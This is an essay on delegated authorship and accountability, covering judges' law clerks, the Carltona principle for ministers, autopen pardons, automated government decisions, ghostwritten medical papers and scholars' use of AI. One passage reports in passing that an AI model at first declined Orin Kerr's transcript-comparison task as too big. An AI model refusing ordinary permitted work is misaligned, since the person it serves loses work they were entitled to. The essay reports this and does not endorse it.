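In the Atlantic Monthly in 2006, Stuart Taylor and Benjamin Wittes called the amount of drafting that Supreme Court justices left to clerks "shocking". They thought no self-respecting justice would leave the writing to "a bunch of kids who have never (or barely) practiced law". They proposed giving each justice a single clerk and keeping that clerk out of the writing.

Critics have a point about workload, since the justices can hardly say that they delegate because they are busier than their predecessors. According to *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019), the Supreme Court decided an average of 180 cases a term in the 1960s and 92 in the 2000s, while the number of clerks doubled from 19 to 38. The critics' point about the clerks' youth is weaker, because a novice's draft can be a good starting point for a judge who knows the case and edits hard.

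Dane quotes Todd Peppers, a historian of the clerks, who has a more specific worry, that the clerk may choose the legal grounds even if the justice decides who wins. The same party can win on a narrow point about the court's jurisdiction or under a complicated new test that will govern thousands of later cases. This may make little difference to the winner, but the grounds may matter more than the result to everyone else.

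The most damaging criticism came from Alex Kozinski, then a judge on the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In 2004 he wrote to a committee on court rules to oppose letting lawyers cite "unpublished" opinions, which appeals courts use to decide many cases and generally don't treat as binding precedent. He said that any nuance in their wording most likely did not reflect the views of the three judges on the panel, and that citing such an opinion as more than a bare result "as explicated by some law clerk or staff attorney" was a subtle kind of fraud. The rule changed anyway, and lawyers can now cite unpublished federal appeals opinions issued since the start of 2007.

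Kozinski was trying to protect the law from careless wording, but his letter implies that in these cases the judges endorse the outcome and not the explanation. The losing side receives several pages of reasons and assumes that three judges endorse those reasons. If Kozinski was right, perhaps nobody with authority does. A one-paragraph opinion that the judges had thought about would be more honest.

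### What the name on an opinion is for

When lawyers interpret an opinion, they don't normally ask what its author privately intended or look at earlier drafts. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has defended this convention, and Dane calls opinions "black boxes" for the same reason. If nobody looks inside, a clerk's drafting shouldn't affect an opinion's legal meaning. Dane quotes the scholars Paul Kahn and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who describe authorship in this setting as "a social practice of accountability" and not the act of drafting.

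But American courts also put a judge's name on most opinions, and lawyers use the names in their arguments. Dane's example comes from *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a 2014 case about whether a for-profit business could claim a religious exemption. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, relied on an opinion that Justice Brennan had written in 1987. The majority replied that she had misread him, because in a 1961 dissent he had accepted that businesses could have such rights. The majority was treating two opinions, 26 years apart, as the work of one consistent mind. Yet Dane recalls that clerks usually drafted Brennan's opinions.

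Dane asks whether lawyers should use judges' names differently once they know that clerks draft opinions. He doubts it, though he isn't sure, because the name on an opinion stands for a figure that readers have partly constructed, as "Shakespeare" does for many readers of the plays. He would also keep signed opinions, because they let a court speak in several distinct voices.

Much of the *Hobby Lobby* argument holds if Brennan reviewed his clerks' drafts with care, because a judge who has adopted both opinions as his own can fairly be asked to reconcile them, whoever wrote the sentences. The argument is weaker where it depends on a particular phrase that a clerk may have chosen in 1987 without having read the 1961 dissent.

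### Can anyone detect the clerk's hand?

Most accounts of life in chambers come from former clerks writing for occasions such as a judge's birthday, and they tend to be flattering, as Wasby (2008) warns in *Clerking for an Appellate Judge*. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of clerks in the opinions themselves.

Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002), in *Ghostwriters on the court?*, compared the first drafts that Justices Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall circulated in the Supreme Court's 1985 term. Powell's procedures called for him and several clerks to work on each opinion, while Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks. The researchers could detect individual clerks' styles in both justices' drafts, but more clearly in Marshall's. The styles were also clearer in separate opinions, where a justice writes only for himself or a few colleagues, than in majority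 opinions.

SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, points out that this may only show how much the clerks collaborated, rather than how much each justice delegated. If three of Powell's clerks worked on a draft, their styles would blur together even if Powell never touched it.

Later studies mostly count function words such as "the" and "which", whose frequency depends more on a writer's habits than on the subject. Rosenthal and Yoon used them to track how much each justice's style varied, assuming that a justice who relies on changing clerks will write less consistently. The variation has grown over time. *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2016) applied a similar measure to all of the Court's decisions and also found evidence that clerks had made individual justices' writing less consistent from year to year.

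These studies relied on guesses about who wrote what, but Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon could check theirs in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012). Judge Frank Easterbrook, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote all his own opinions except that he let each clerk draft one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. The researchers took 1,630 opinions published under his name and added 26 by his colleagues on the court. They scored how much each opinion's style differed from Easterbrook's, using rare words, function words, punctuation and the pattern of the hundred most common words. He then told them, in confidence, which ones his clerks had drafted.

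The planted opinions ranked on average at about the 26th percentile for suspicion. Lower numbers are more suspicious, and guesswork would have produced an average of 50. The clerks' drafts ranked at about the 45th percentile, barely better than chance. Training the method on half of the clerks' opinions improved this only to the 40th percentile for the other half, and the gain wasn't statistically significant.

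Easterbrook's clerks had spent most of a year learning how he wrote, and he edited their drafts heavily, so the study can't separate their imitation from his revision. A clerk's draft can end up looking almost exactly like the judge's own work. This resemblance doesn't prove that the judge did the thinking, since a good mimic could write a whole opinion in his style for him to sign unread. But a judge who writes nearly all his own opinions can at least easily spot a draft that sounds wrong.

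### Do clerks change votes?

A clerk seems much less able to influence a justice's vote than the wording of an opinion. Rehnquist thought it absurd that an eminent judge would abandon his views because "a stripling clerk" told him to. Peppers and Zorn (2008) tested this in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, using data on the party loyalties of 532 former clerks, and estimated that the clerks' politics affected votes about a third as much as the justices' own ideology did. But justices tend to hire clerks who agree with them. A justice who drifts left will hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes, so the clerks will seem to have caused the change.

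Bonica and colleagues got round this problem by using the timing of hiring. Justices usually choose clerks long before they start. Former clerks who answered the researchers' survey were hired ten months ahead on average. A new group of clerks therefore reflects the justice's views at the time of hiring. If the justice's votes shift when the clerks arrive, and the justice's views didn't happen to change at the same time, the clerks are the likely cause. The researchers measured clerks' politics by their political donations, which they found for 72% of 1,599 clerks. They then compared changes in the clerks' politics with changes in the justices' votes, using 66,209 votes cast between 1960 and 2009.

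The average effect was small. A justice with his or her most conservative group of clerks would cast about 4% more conservative votes than with the most liberal group, or roughly two extra votes in every hundred. Clerks from the two terms before and the two terms after had no detectable effect, as one would expect if the current clerks were responsible. The true effect may be about twice as large, because the data omit clerks who never donated, which probably lowers the estimate.

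The effect was much larger in important cases. It was 17% in cases that made the front page of the New York Times, 22% in cases that experts rated as legally significant, and 12% in cases that divided the justices. Bonica and colleagues take this as a sign that clerks persuade justices. If justices were simply handing over decisions, they would presumably do it in dull cases, where the researchers found almost no influence.

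A justice who changes her mind because a clerk gave her a good argument can still answer for her decision, because she can repeat the argument to anyone who asks. But a clerk who cares about a big case can also influence her by leaving an awkward fact out of a memo, and then she couldn't explain what had changed her mind. Bonica and colleagues accept that both may happen, and votes alone don't show which one did. They also checked whether clerks had more influence on justices who let them write first drafts. The estimate suggested that clerks did, but it was too imprecise to settle the question.

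They do mention one case in which a draft apparently changed the result. In 1963 Richard Posner, who later became a judge and interviewed 75 of his colleagues about their clerks, was clerking for Brennan. He misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the side the justices had voted against. Brennan and the others found it convincing and changed their votes.

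## How can ministers and presidents answer for decisions their staff make?

A British minister may never hear of a decision that the law treats as his own, whereas a judge at least sees the opinion she signs. Officials refuse benefits and revoke licences in the minister's name, and anyone who challenges such a decision in court brings the case against him. He has to answer for the decision even though he neither originated nor endorsed it.

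### The factory and the assistant secretary

The rule comes from a wartime dispute over a factory. Emergency regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works, whose First Commissioner was the minister of works, to requisition property. An assistant secretary in the ministry, a civil servant, decided to requisition a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The company argued that a commissioner should have made the decision personally. In 1943 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and Lord Greene gave two reasons.

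The first reason was practical. Ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", according to a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). There were thousands of wartime requisitions, and the minister could not have been meant to consider each one himself. The second reason was constitutional. The minister must answer to Parliament for whatever his officials do under his authority. If he leaves an important decision to someone too junior to make it competently, he must answer for that choice too.

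This is now called the Carltona principle. Under an older rule, someone to whom Parliament gives a power may not delegate it. The courts get round this rule by holding that the minister has not delegated anything. In a 1968 case about breath-testing equipment, quoted by the legal scholar Paul Daly in *Escape from Carltona?* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020), the court explained that the official "acts as the Minister himself". The barrister Lock points out in *The Gerry Adams judgment* (2020) that the official therefore needs neither specific permission beforehand nor ratification afterwards. In ordinary ratification, a principal reviews what someone has done on his behalf and adopts it. Under Carltona, the minister has nothing to adopt because the decision was his from the start.

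Greene's second reason is weaker in practice than in theory, because members of Parliament can ask about only a tiny share of officials' decisions. But the minister can't excuse a decision by replying that an official made it, and a court can quash it either way.

### What the minister has to know

The Carltona principle covers officials' actions but not their knowledge. Merrow Golden explains the difference in a talk published with Fegan (2020), *The Carltona principle and the Supreme Court judgment in R v Adams*. Ministers had banned a herbal tranquilliser called kava-kava without knowing that a leading expert opposed the ban and had published his reasons. The government argued that the ministers legally knew whatever the officials advising them knew.

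In 2005 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Justice Sedley objected that it would allow one person to hold the knowledge and another, without it, to make the decision. He called this "the law according to Sir Humphrey Appleby", after the civil servant in a television comedy who outmanoeuvres his minister.

An official who knows the case may therefore decide it in the minister's name, or the minister may decide it after a proper briefing. An Australian judgment that Sedley relied on allows a minister to use a summary instead of reading every paper, and officials can leave out trivial facts. But if they omit an important fact that the minister was bound to consider, the decision is unlawful because the minister has not considered it. In 2013 the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to the closure of a fund that helped disabled people live independently. Officials had not given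 the minister an adequate idea of how many people feared losing that independence.

This rule transfers easily to AI. In 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, one of which sorts the responses to public consultations. If such a tool leaves an important objection out of a summary, the minister has missed it, just as if an official had left it out.

### When the minister must decide in person

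Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was interned without trial in Northern Ireland in 1973. He tried to escape on Christmas Eve and again the following July, and was sentenced to 18 months and three years in prison for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 opinion, found in the government's archives, in which a government legal adviser concluded that an internment order was probably valid only if the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had considered the case personally. A junior minister had signed Adams's order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had ever considered it.

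The legislation dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. The Secretary of State could make an order if it appeared to him that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Either he or a junior minister could sign an order "of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought that the separation must have been deliberate, and that Whitelaw, as Secretary of State, therefore had to make the decision himself.

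Kerr found support in the seriousness of the power, which allowed detention without trial and potentially without limit. Personal decisions were also feasible, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order himself. Kerr contrasted an earlier case in which the courts had let junior ministers set the minimum terms that life prisoners served. That job had involved 274 mandatory life cases in 1990 alone, and those prisoners had all been tried. The court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from lawful custody because his custody had never been lawful.

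Kerr also doubted, without deciding the point, that courts should presume that Carltona applies unless a statute excludes it. Lock expected a string of challenges to decisions that officials had taken. *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona*, by the legal scholar Richard Ekins and the former parliamentary drafter Stephen Laws, maintains that the court misread the legislation and cast doubt on a principle that underpins British government. Daly, by contrast, argued that the result was quite traditional because statutes had always been able to exclude Carltona. But he objected to calling the principle a presumption, because in his view officials simply are the minister unless the law requires the minister to decide personally.

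Daly is probably right about the result. Critics can fairly say that the wording was less clear than Kerr thought, since the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal had read the same two paragraphs the other way. But the rule rests partly on the idea that ministers can't make every decision personally, so it has less force where one minister made them all.

The government sided with the critics. In the written statement *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), the Secretary of State announced clauses that would retrospectively treat junior ministers' internment orders as his predecessors' own, and so prevent compensation claims. The clauses replace provisions of a 2023 Act with the same aim, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform*. The House of Commons passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October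 2026, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026), and it had its second reading in the House of Lords on 2 December.

The statement attributes the 2020 ruling to Whitelaw's failure to sign the order. But the legislation allowed a junior minister to sign, and the court objected because Whitelaw had not made the decision. The statement also argues that he would have decided the same way on the same material. Perhaps he would, but a law that requires a senior minister to decide makes him consider the question before somebody loses their liberty. Parliament can't achieve that afterwards by treating the order as Whitelaw's.

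### Who chooses what the minister sees?

Under Australia's Migration Act, the immigration minister may replace a tribunal's decision with one that is better for the visa applicant if he thinks this is in the public interest. Only the minister personally may use this power. He has no duty to consider any request to use it, but when he uses it he must give Parliament his reasons.

In 2016 Australia's immigration minister instructed officials to send him requests only if the case had "unique or exceptional circumstances". Officials decided that two applicants' cases did not, and closed the files. The applicants won in the High Court of Australia by six votes to one in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). The majority reasoned that judging whether a case is exceptional enough requires evaluating the public interest, which the Migration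 Act allowed only the minister to do.

Three of the judges said the minister could instead have set objective criteria in advance and refused to consider any case that failed them. A rule that screened out requests without a particular document would presumably be lawful, because an official applying it makes no judgment about the public interest. Another judge, James Edelman, distrusted the neat categories in this reasoning and preferred to examine each arrangement in context. Simon Steward, who dissented, saw the instructions as "a sensible administrative mechanism", Daly reports in Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*.

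Steward has a point that applicants may gain little from a right to have the minister personally ignore their requests, since he could lawfully have ignored them all. But under the instructions he could not properly answer for the cases he didn't see. If ten files reach his desk, he can explain what he did with them, but he can't tell whether a more deserving applicant was among the hundreds that officials had closed. A Supreme Court justice who relies on a clerk's memo to reject a petition has a similar problem, though the justice still casts the vote.

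### The one who decides must hear

The nearest American counterpart comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, had set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling animals. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments. The law entitled them to a full hearing, and Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear."

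He allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, so Wallace did not have to sit through the testimony. But the person who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence himself. Sedley ruled similarly on the kava-kava ban that staff may prepare the material, but their knowledge is no substitute for the decision-maker's.

The case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938. By then Wallace had testified that he had dipped into the long record and had relied mostly on written arguments and conversations with his staff. The Court accepted this and declined to probe his mental processes further, but it struck down his order because of how the findings were prepared. Officials from the side of the department that had argued for lower fees had drafted them, Wallace had signed them with few changes, and the agents had no chance to respond before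 the order came out. Hughes's opinion appeared on the same day as Stone's footnote, which Lusky had ghostwritten. But Lusky worked only for the judge, while the people who drafted Wallace's findings had taken a side in the dispute.

When the dispute reached the Court again in 1941, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that nobody should have questioned Wallace about how he had reached his decision. Lawyers had asked him how much of the record he had read and what he had discussed with subordinates. Frankfurter pointed out that they could not put such questions to a judge. Later courts have allowed exceptions, mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith or when an agency has left no adequate explanation of its decision.

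The rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision makes it hard to enforce the rule that they must weigh the evidence themselves. An official who studies the file and one who signs whatever arrives can leave identical papers behind, and the person who lost usually can't ask which of them decided the case. But if every loser could cross-examine the secretary, he would have little time for anything else, and his staff would be wary of giving him frank advice. Courts can also still test the published reasons against the evidence. This catches bad reasoning and invented facts, but it is much less useful when the evidence would support either result and the only complaint is that the official never weighed it.

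The same rule would also hide most use of AI. Suppose an official gives a case file to an AI model, asks for a decision with reasons, and signs the result unread. If the decision cited a made-up precedent, a court might ask how it was produced. But if the reasons were competent, the court would normally have no occasion to find out that nobody in the agency had made the judgment.

### The president's pen

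The autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink, separates signing from deciding more sharply than a clerk's draft does. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature Be Affixed to It* that he need not hold the pen himself. The office relied on a long-established legal understanding that a person can sign a document through someone else's hand, but it said the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama followed this advice in 2011, when he had an aide use the autopen to sign an extension of surveillance powers while he was in France.

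The practice became a political dispute in March 2025, when President Donald Trump declared some of Joe Biden's pardons void because Biden had used an autopen and, Trump alleged, knew nothing about them. In June Trump ordered an investigation, and Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. In July Biden told the New York Times that he had approved the pardons orally, but that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the selection criteria rather than each name. In October Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a report arguing that actions without proper records of Biden's own approval were invalid. In November Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen.

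Under the reasoning of the 2005 opinion, what matters is whether Biden made the decision, not whether a machine signed it. His pardons of well-known individuals are fairly easy to defend if he approved each one. The group decisions are harder to defend. *Davis* has no legal force in the United States, but its distinction is helpful here. If Biden's standards depended on facts such as the offence and the length of the sentence, his aides were only applying his decision, but if the standards left aides to judge who deserved mercy, they were making part of it.

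Trump's announcement matters more for pardons than for executive orders. A president can revoke an executive order however his predecessor signed it, but the Constitution gives him no express power to take back a predecessor's pardon. A challenger would have to show that Biden never granted the pardon, although Biden says he did. Biden's statement is useful as evidence of what he decided in office, but it can't ratify a pardon that an aide granted without him, because he no longer has the power to grant one.

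Presidents can delegate more openly than ministers do under Carltona, which lets an official decide in the minister's name. Dane's comparison of judges with the other branches suggests that nobody expects a president to do all the work himself. A federal statute lets him assign many of his legal functions to senior officials, but he must do so in writing and publish the assignment, so the public can see who is deciding. The statute expressly leaves him responsible for what they do.

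### Can software stand where the official stood?

Unlike an autopen, which signs decisions somebody has already made, some machines send out what look like decisions when nobody has made one. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a computer-generated letter to a Mr Pintarich, whom it had assessed for about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in interest charges. The letter appeared to accept about A$839,000 in full settlement. It was unsigned, but the deputy commissioner's name was in the signature block, according to the article *‘It is a bad look’*. The office then insisted that he still owed interest, which a senior tax official described as a bad look.

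In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) reports that the majority agreed with Pintarich about the letter's natural meaning but held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process, which nobody had done. Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, doubted that this test could suit every case now that automated systems could make complex decisions without human thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal because it thought the appeal had too little prospect of success.

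The majority had reason to be cautious, since a faulty template could otherwise cost the public a great deal of money. But the ruling rewards carelessness, because the tax office escaped the consequences of its own letter by showing that nobody had thought about what it meant. Pintarich would have had a much better case if an official had read the letter carefully and approved it. By contrast, a judge who signs an opinion must still answer for a clerk's mistakes in it.

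Legislatures can declare that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Australia's Migration Act does so for certain decisions that a computer program makes under the minister's arrangements. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows either an official or a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions on benefits, but the computer must be one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The British wording is better because it requires an official to be in charge of the computer, in addition to the minister who answers for it. Neither statute guarantees that the person responsible can explain a particular decision.

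Without a statute of this kind, it's doubtful that Carltona covers software. Greene's first reason applies easily, since a department that handles millions of claims is even less able to put each one before the minister. His second is harder to extend, because he assumed that a minister would entrust important work to experienced officials, who can explain to him what they did when Parliament or a court asks. A minister can answer for choosing a piece of software, but he may have no way to find out why it refused a particular claim.

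In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that English public law grew up around human officials who had to account for their decisions in court. A public body that defends a decision has a duty of candour, which means it must give the court all the material that explains what it did. If officials can't interpret the automated system they used, they may be unable to comply. Sales also thinks automation can make decisions more consistent and leave better records, and he takes some hope from how judges adapted the law to large bureaucracies.

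Two of his examples show that courts can hold a department to account for a machine, at least when people can find out what it does. The software for Universal Credit, a British benefit, counted wages in the month they arrived. Some claimants whose payday fell on a weekend or holiday therefore seemed to have earned two salaries in one month, and lost much of their benefit. The government argued that it needed a simple automated system, but the Court of Appeal found the arrangement irrational. The same court held that the police in South Wales had breached their equality duty by using facial recognition software without satisfying themselves that it had no unacceptable racial bias. The benefits case was easier because the software followed a rule that anyone could read and criticise. Officials who use an AI model that weighs hundreds of details about a claimant may have no such rule to defend.

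British data protection law also treats machines differently from officials. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone must tell them about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. An official who decides in a minister's name has no similar duty to reveal that the minister was not involved. The safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, so a department that has an official review the software's output may no longer have to tell the claimant about the software.

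Most civil servants who use AI are in that intermediate position: they ask it for a draft and send the result under their own authority or a minister's. The rules for them are mostly guidance without legal force. Australia's interim guidance of 2023 told public servants that they must be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Both leave the person responsible for what the tool produces, and neither generally requires staff to mention AI in every document it helped to draft. Consultants have also sold governments reports containing AI errors, so governments can't rely on their own staff's habits alone.

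If an official reads the file, checks an AI model's draft against it and agrees with the reasons, Carltona should apply as usual. The official has made the decision, and the law treats it as the minister's. But if she approves two hundred drafts a day and reads none of the files, she is deciding cases she knows nothing about, as Sedley warned. The judges in *Pintarich* might have doubted that she was making decisions.

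## Why must researchers credit help that judges leave unnamed?

In the first footnote of his 2025 lecture on automated government, Lord Sales thanks his judicial assistant, Monty Fynn, for "excellent assistance" in preparing the text. Judicial assistants are the UK Supreme Court's nearest equivalent to law clerks. The court's judgments customarily don't thank them, so a reader couldn't tell from a judgment whether Fynn had helped with it. But a lecture is scholarship, and scholars expect one another to credit their helpers.

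### Who counts as an author?

Medical journals have some of the most detailed rules on credit. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. She must have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content, and she must have approved the final version. She must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are properly investigated.

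A judge who edits her clerk's draft carefully could meet the last three conditions, since critical review counts as much as drafting. The first demands more than a judge's signature implies, because it depends on who did the research.

Anyone who helped but doesn't meet the four conditions for authorship should appear in the acknowledgements, with a description of what they did. This includes a professor who only raised the money and a hired writer who only wrote up the results. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may assume that these people endorse the findings.

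Louis Lusky would have had a good claim to authorship under the ICMJE rules, since he conceived and drafted most of the *Carolene Products* footnote. The rules don't let senior authors exclude a colleague by denying him the chance to review and approve the paper, so Stone would have had to offer Lusky a say in the final text. A court can't give a clerk that say, because a clerk has no authority to decide a case. That lack of authority explains why clerks aren't co-authors of opinions, but it doesn't explain why judges don't thank them.

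Research assistants' credit depends a good deal on the field. Law professors usually thank them in an article's first footnote, as Sales did, and historians tend to do it in a preface. In a laboratory, an assistant who collects or analyses data may have a claim to authorship, because ICMJE's first condition covers that work. The difference makes some sense, since a laboratory's main contribution is often its data, while a law article's is usually its argument. It is still hard on a student who may get only a line of thanks for a summer spent comparing documents for a law professor, when a summer spent analysing blood samples might have made them a co-author.

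Credit matters in research because researchers get jobs and grants largely based on what they have published, whereas a law clerk can build a career on a judge's recommendation without having a byline.

### The ghostwritten papers on hormone therapy

Readers can also be harmed when authors hide who helped them. From the late 1990s, the drug company Wyeth paid a firm called DesignWrite to produce medical articles promoting its hormone treatments for menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs later brought claims over breast cancer they developed while taking one of these drugs, Prempro. About 1,500 internal documents became public after PLoS Medicine and the New York Times intervened in the litigation. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how the articles were produced. She had been a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs, but much of her evidence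 comes from the companies' own emails and plans.

DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth. It worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft, then sent this company-approved version to the academic who would sign it. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped submit to a journal. DesignWrite received $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and, at first, $20,000 for each review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing.

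Some of the academics took authorship seriously. A DesignWrite employee wrote to Sandra Leiblum that "we become your postdocs!" and promised her complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors in the outline and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. A judge who treated a clerk's draft that way would be doing her job well. Another academic tried and failed to have the ghostwriter named as a co-author.

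But a postdoc is a junior researcher who works with the professor and would normally share the byline, whereas DesignWrite worked for Wyeth. The academics could generally revise the drafts only if they kept the marketing messages. When one wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss for practising doctors, those at a planning meeting agreed, as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. The officials who drafted Henry Wallace's findings on stockyard fees had also taken a side, but the stockyard agents at least knew who their opponents were.

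Doctors who read the articles knew much less. One set, published as a journal supplement, went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article, or the "key messages" drawn up in advance, one of which was that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer was weak. In 2002 a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, showed that the treatment increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

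Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, disputed Fugh-Berman's conclusions in Scientific American's *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry*, objecting that she had ignored the articles' rigorous peer review. It added that it now requires academic authors to be involved throughout the writing. But DesignWrite's ghostwriters also drafted replies to the peer reviewers. When a reviewer wanted to change a sentence denying any definitive causal link between estrogen therapy and breast cancer, the ghostwriters wrote that the change was unjustified. The reviewer presumably thought the named author had written this. By contrast, when Hughes objected to the footnote, Stone replied himself.

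An academic who had written every reply himself and believed every sentence would still have misled his readers. Wyeth had a large part in deciding which studies to discuss and what to conclude from them, but readers took the academic's name as a sign that a specialist with nothing to sell had made those decisions. A review article can mislead through what it omits even if each sentence is true, and a signer who works from the company's draft may never notice the omission. The signer's willingness to take the blame later does little for a patient who has already taken the drug. An accurate note about DesignWrite and Wyeth would have let doctors read the article more sceptically from the start.

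Fugh-Berman's own article shows how such a note works. She declares her paid work for the plaintiffs and thanks one of their lawyers for a document she relied on, so a sceptical reader knows where to look for bias. She also reports that one case is disputed. A federal appeals court described a 2003 paper signed by John Eden as ghostwritten, but the journal's publisher later investigated and told Eden it disagreed.

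### Is an AI model just a law clerk?

In April 2026, two American law professors disagreed about whether scholars who use AI are in the same position as judges who use law clerks. Daniel Solove said that an AI model is just a law clerk. If he is right, a professor who directs a model, edits its draft and signs the result is doing what judges routinely do, and owes readers no more explanation than judges do. Orin Kerr replied that a judicial opinion speaks for an institution, while scholarship speaks for a person, like a jazz solo.

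The comparison with jazz fits some scholarship. People go to hear a saxophonist improvise to find out what she will do with the tune. If she mimed to another player's recording, they would feel cheated, even if she offered to answer for every note. But the losing side in a lawsuit needs an opinion to give the court's decision and the reasons the court stands behind. On Kerr's view, then, a scholar's name implies that she originated the work, while a judge's name implies only that he endorses it.

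But people also read scholarship simply to find something out. *What Do You Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026) gives the background to a case of this kind that Kerr had recently been working on. In 2021 he published an article about whether the right against self-incrimination protects people from having to unlock their phones. It relied on the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr, where lawyers argued over whether Burr's secretary had to testify about a letter in cipher. Kerr took their arguments from a transcript by a lawyer named Robertson. In 2025 he learned that another lawyer, Carpenter, had also made a transcript, and a quick skim showed that the two differed.

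Kerr felt obliged to compare the transcripts and tell readers about any differences that mattered. This would have taken him a long time, so he gave the job to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (Kerr, 2026) describes about 30 rounds of prompting over a few hours. The model first declined the task as too big. It then had trouble with page numbers, and Kerr kept finding errors in spot checks. He made more progress after asking for images of the matching passages side by side, although at first only about a third of the pairs were correct. The final 22-page memo reported that the transcripts agreed on every point of substance.

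He didn't know how to describe his part in the memo. He ruled out publishing it as its sole author: "Even if I checked it, I didn't write it." Calling himself a co-author also seemed odd, since he and Claude were not two scholars who had worked together. He thought he might be its "prompter" or director. If he could find the time, he planned to use the memo as he uses his research assistants' memos, as a guide to what to look for when he does the work himself. Otherwise he would post it online with his own introduction, clearly labelled as written by AI.

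Both plans are honest, but the jazz solo doesn't explain why he needs either of them. People would read a comparison of two transcripts to learn whether they match, and hardly anyone would read it for Kerr's personal voice. The label would warn them that the answer came from a model whose work he had only spot-checked. They would also want to know that the model had started from the 2021 article it was supposed to test, so it might have overlooked what Kerr overlooked, even though he asked it to look for arguments he had missed. If he read both transcripts and confirmed every match, the memo would be about as reliable as his own work, and the only remaining question would be who deserved the credit.

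Team science is another difficulty for Kerr's distinction. Some physics papers have thousands of authors. A collaboration of that size is much more like an institution than a person, so on Kerr's reasoning it might leave its helpers unnamed, as courts do. In practice, such groups publish long lists of names. ICMJE lets a large group put a collective name on its paper, but the group must still identify the members who can take credit and responsibility as authors, and each of them must meet all four conditions.

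Dissenting opinions pose the opposite problem for Kerr's distinction. A dissenting judge speaks for herself against the institution, so the distinction suggests that she should write the dissent herself or credit the clerk who did. American judges often do neither, and Wahlbeck and colleagues found clerks' styles easier to detect in separate opinions than in majority ones. Kerr could reply that a dissent is still an official act, because only a judge who sat on the case can issue one. This is a fair answer, but it means that what matters is whether the writing is official rather than how many people are speaking.

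The line is easier to defend when it is drawn there. A court's opinion has legal force whoever drafted it, but readers have to judge a scholar's paper on its evidence and, where they can't check the evidence, on how far they trust the people who gathered it. They also use the paper to decide who deserves credit for a finding. Kerr's account best suits essays that people read for the author's own judgement, which include much legal scholarship.

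### What journals require of authors who use AI

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, researchers must describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data or figures goes in the methods section. Authors may not list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

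Crediting AI for help with writing treats it much like a human assistant, whom authors should also acknowledge. But a person who contributes something more important, such as a paper's central idea, can become an author, whereas an AI model that does the same is mentioned in a note.

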